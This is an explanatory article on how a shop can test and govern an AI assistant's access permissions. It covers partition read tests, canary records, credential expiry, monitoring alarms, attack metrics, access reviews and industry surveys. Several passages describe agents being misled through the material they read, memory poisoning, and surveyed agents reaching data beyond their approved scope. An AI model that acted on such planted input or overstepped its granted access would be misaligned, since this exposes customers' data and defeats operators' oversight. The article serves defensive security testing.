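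Next, the shop can run its policies in log-only mode, in which AWS's gateway records what it would have decided about each request but blocks nothing. AWS recommends this mainly to find legitimate requests that a new policy would refuse. The shop can also check the log for requests that the policies would allow but that it expected them to refuse. But the log covers only requests made during the trial, so it won't reveal a dangerous permission that nobody used. The shop also has to keep its existing restrictions in force, since the new policies aren't blocking anything yet.

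To test unused memory permissions, the shop can try to read every partition as every identity. Suppose it creates ten test customers, each with a partition. The shared product notes and the personnel assistant's memory bring the total to 12 partitions. The 13 identities are the ten customers, a support employee, the personnel assistant and a visitor who hasn't signed in. With four ways of reading memory, there are 12 × 13 × 4 = 624 tests, few enough for a program to run after every change. The shop should write down the correct result of each test beforehand. Most should be refusals, but each customer must still be able to reach her own records.

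The tests should include AWS's operation for listing every actor in a memory store. It could reveal who the shop's customers are, although it returns no conversations. Its address contains no customer identifier that a rule could compare with the token, so the simplest option is to deny the assistant access to it. Some tests should also run two customers' chats at once, in case the host mixes up their tokens.

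A marked record can reveal leaks that these direct reads miss. The shop puts an invented complaint with a unique order number in each partition, then has the assistant do ordinary work for other customers. Afterwards, the shop searches for those numbers in replies, other partitions, outgoing tool calls and the context the host sent to the model. Checking the context catches records that the model read but didn't repeat. An extraction job might drop the number when it summarises a complaint, so the record should also contain an odd fact that a summary would probably keep, such as the delivery of a purple kettle to a lighthouse. Finding no markers is only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

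The shop also has to confirm that expired access stops working. If the assistant has a ten-minute lease on the card charges, a tester repeats the read in the eleventh minute, first through the host and then directly against the billing service. She does the same with any token the assistant passed to a sub-agent, and with access the shop withdrew early. Cancelling the task is by itself weak evidence that access has ended, as the delayed operations in Zhu and Wang's revocation tests showed.

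Expiry can also cause failures if nobody is responsible for renewing a credential that an agent still needs. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an agent was using an expired credential. Nobody noticed the problem until systems broke, and finding the cause took a long time because the company kept almost no records of what its non-human accounts did.

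Finally, testers should try to mislead the agent through the material it reads and to corrupt its memory, again in a separate environment. AWS recommends simulating memory poisoning, in which false records influence later sessions. Zhou and Zhang would also introduce time-outs, simultaneous requests and withdrawn approvals, because these can cause faults that a run without them may never expose.

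### Alarms after launch

Tests can't cover every case, so the shop also needs to monitor the live system. AWS suggests alarms for attempts to read across namespaces, for a single agent writing to memory unusually often, and for a sudden rise in failed extraction jobs. It also recommends periodically checking what the extraction job has saved, including whether its filter is removing personal information.

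An attempt to read across partitions deserves attention even when the gateway refuses it, because another route to the data may still be open. The assistant has no routine reason to request another customer's partition during a chat, so the attempt may point to a bug, an attack or a poor plan by the assistant.

### What to measure

Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to measure both what an agent does and which unauthorised effects its controls still allow. For the shop's assistant, testers could count the operations that its credentials permit but its policy doesn't. For the coding assistant with the broad GitHub token, the count would be 1,998 combinations of tool and repository.

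When an agent attempts something outside its grant, testers should record whether the controls blocked it. Many blocked attempts suggest that the agent chooses tools badly, like many of the models in ToolPrivBench. If an attempt succeeds, the controls have failed too, and better choices by the agent would hide that failure without fixing it. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attacks that achieve their aim.

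The false denial rate is the share of permitted calls that the system refuses. Task completion is the share of ordinary tasks the agent finishes correctly, and a task shouldn't count if the agent overreached to finish it. Zhou and Zhang would give each test task an explicit grant and check the recorded effects against it. This lets an agent pass with any authorised plan, even one the testers hadn't thought of. The shop also needs to count approval prompts per task and measure the delay, including time spent waiting for an answer.

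Another measure is how much extra access the agent holds and for how long. Each permission above the baseline scores a weight for its power multiplied by the number of minutes the agent holds it, and the total is the sum of these scores. Parkinson and colleagues use weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. With these weights, ten minutes of read access to the card charges scores 10 and two minutes of the refund permission scores 6, so the whole complaint scores 16. An administrator's credential that stays active for 30 days scores 9 × 43,200 = 388,800, even if nobody uses it. The measure is good at exposing forgotten access, but it doesn't account for how sensitive the data is.

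A low attack success rate can be misleading without the other measures. Suppose the shop tests three versions of its assistant, each with 200 attacks and 200 ordinary tasks, and gets these invented results:

| Measure | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks that succeeded | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 62 | 184 | 178 |
| Permitted calls wrongly refused (%) | 45 | 1 | 3 |
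| Unauthorised operations still possible | 0 | 1,850 | 12 |
| Approval prompts per task | 2.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average delay per task | 9 minutes | None | 40 seconds |
| Weighted minutes of extra access per task | 1 | 540 | 16 |

Version A stops every attack but also blocks most of the work. Version B's model resists nearly all of these attacks, but it holds an administrator's credential for an hour on each task, so a new attack that fools the model could use any of 1,850 operations the shop never approved. Attacks succeed most often against Version C, but it is still the best choice for the shop because the shop can examine the 12 remaining operations one by one and remove the most harmful first.

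The differences in the attack rate may also be due to chance. When no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on the true success rate is roughly 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. Version A's result of no successful attacks is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 per cent. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a determined attacker will try others.

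### Gaps that tests can miss

Testing one route provides little evidence about the others. All 624 reads could give the right answer while the assistant's AWS role still allowed batch operations, which the Cedar policies can't check record by record. The shop has to deny those operations in the role, then try one to confirm that it's blocked.

Tool servers, the programs that run tools for agents, often have their own credentials, as the shop's reporting tool does. Surapani and colleagues cite research finding that servers using the Model Context Protocol frequently run with broad access to the machine they are on. A tester therefore has to check the server's access as well as the agent's token.

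Shared service accounts cause a different problem. If the assistant, a nightly stock report and an old reporting script all log in to the database under one account, that account needs enough access for all three. The database log can't show which of them read a record, and disabling the account to stop the assistant also stops the stock report. With a separate account for each, the shop can narrow one account's access or disable it without affecting the others.

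A test result can also go out of date when a tool's behaviour changes, for instance if the courier's tracking tool starts sending customers' addresses to an analytics company. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which list the data a tool may access, where it may send that data and what it may change. The system could compare the contract for each new version of a tool with the approved policy before letting the agent use that version.

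The system may block legitimate work if a contract lists effects the tool can't produce, and may miss a violation if the contract leaves out an effect the tool can produce. The check would also fail if the courier didn't update its contract. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest combining the tool's description with isolated trial runs and tracking of the data it sends out. The shop could repeat the trials whenever the courier announces an update, and periodically to catch unannounced ones.

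### Access reviews

In an access review, the shop checks whether each permission is still needed. It lists every agent's permissions, who approved each one, what it was for and when the agent last used it. If the assistant hasn't changed a delivery address in three months, the shop can remove its permission to do so and let the assistant request it again. The review also has to include agents that nobody uses any more, because their credentials may still work.

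Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) suggests that reviews are a weak point. Of the IT and security leaders surveyed, 94 per cent were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent gave them least-privilege access. The rest relied on broad standing permissions that they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. Companies had paused or abandoned 31 per cent of their agent pilots, often without removing the agents' credentials. Among companies that restricted agents to an approved list of outside tools, 49 per cent had a dedicated team that regularly audited the list.

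Cequence sells protection for agents, and SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) gives the sample size as only 202 people. But Sophos (2026), another security vendor, reports a similar weakness in older kinds of automation. Only 34 per cent of the organisations it surveyed regularly audited or rotated (replaced) the credentials of service accounts and other non-human identities.

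### What organisations report

Three larger surveys from 2026, by 1Password, Delinea and Illumio, asked companies how well they control their agents. 1Password sells credential management, Delinea sells identity and access controls, and Illumio sells software that limits which systems can communicate, so all three benefit if companies worry about what their agents can reach.

Atwell reports 1Password's survey, and Delinea (2026) published its own. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covers Illumio's. Their main questions about access and oversight were different:

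| Sponsor | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff, half in IT or security and half developers | The data agents may access, and the data they can access in practice | Agents accessed unapproved data at 41% of organisations |
| Delinea | 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries, at organisations with at least 500 staff that use AI | Whether an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year | 87% said yes |
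| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Whether they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% said yes |
| Illumio | The same people | Whether they could see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% said yes |

Illumio's two results on visibility show how much wording matters. Most respondents claimed some visibility, but only about half could do what an investigator would need after an incident. About a quarter also reported that an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have.

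That quarter's figures from 1Password (41 per cent) and Delinea (87 per cent) aren't comparable, though they appear to describe the same problem. Delinea's figure includes suspected cases, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*. Clubic reports that about three quarters of the leaders behind that figure had confirmed theirs, which would be roughly 65 per cent of the whole sample. For 1Password's figure, Atwell writes that agents "are accessing" unapproved data, but the accompanying chart shows what they can access, so some of the 41 per cent may reflect permissions that no agent has used.

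All these answers also depend on what respondents know. A third of the IT and security staff in 1Password's survey had no idea how many agents or other non-human identities their company used. Half of the respondents who called their company's approach "highly secure" said they could not fully see which agents use credentials. Companies like these could easily miss an agent that exceeded its permissions, so the true rates may be higher than the reported ones, even though the surveys' sponsors have a reason to prefer alarming results.

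The answers about specific controls are probably more reliable than those about how often agents misbehave, because a security leader is more likely to know whether a control exists. In Delinea's survey, 99.7 per cent had a formal policy on what data AI could access, but about 51 per cent checked access against it in real time. Forty-two per cent had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when a session ended. Only 19 per cent noticed the latest out-of-scope access as it happened, and 55 per cent took at least a day to notice it. Among the developers in 1Password's survey, 40 per cent gave agents access that continued after the task ended.

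In a separate Delinea survey of 2,250 employees outside IT, 76 per cent said they had at some point bypassed the required approval for using AI. Of the IT leaders Delinea surveyed, 34 per cent said the most recent grant of access to an AI tool had come from a business team without oversight or an employee without formal approval. A test of the official approval process would miss those grants, so an access review has to look for connections that employees set up themselves.

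When an agent misuses its access, a company may not be able to find out who granted it. Only 36 per cent of the IT leaders Delinea surveyed could always trace sensitive access to the person who authorised it. 1Password's respondents disagreed about who is responsible for an agent's actions, and 5 per cent said the agent was. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 1Password's Jason Meller argues that responsibility belongs to whoever authorised the access, regardless of who wrote the prompts. 1Password is building a product that records that person's name with each credential.

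Illumio also asked companies to name their two main controls for AI. About a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common answer. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara thinks companies put this off because they don't want to disrupt a useful agent, and then rarely return to it. He suggests starting with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would harm the company most, writing down the three or four things it needs to do, and limiting it to those.
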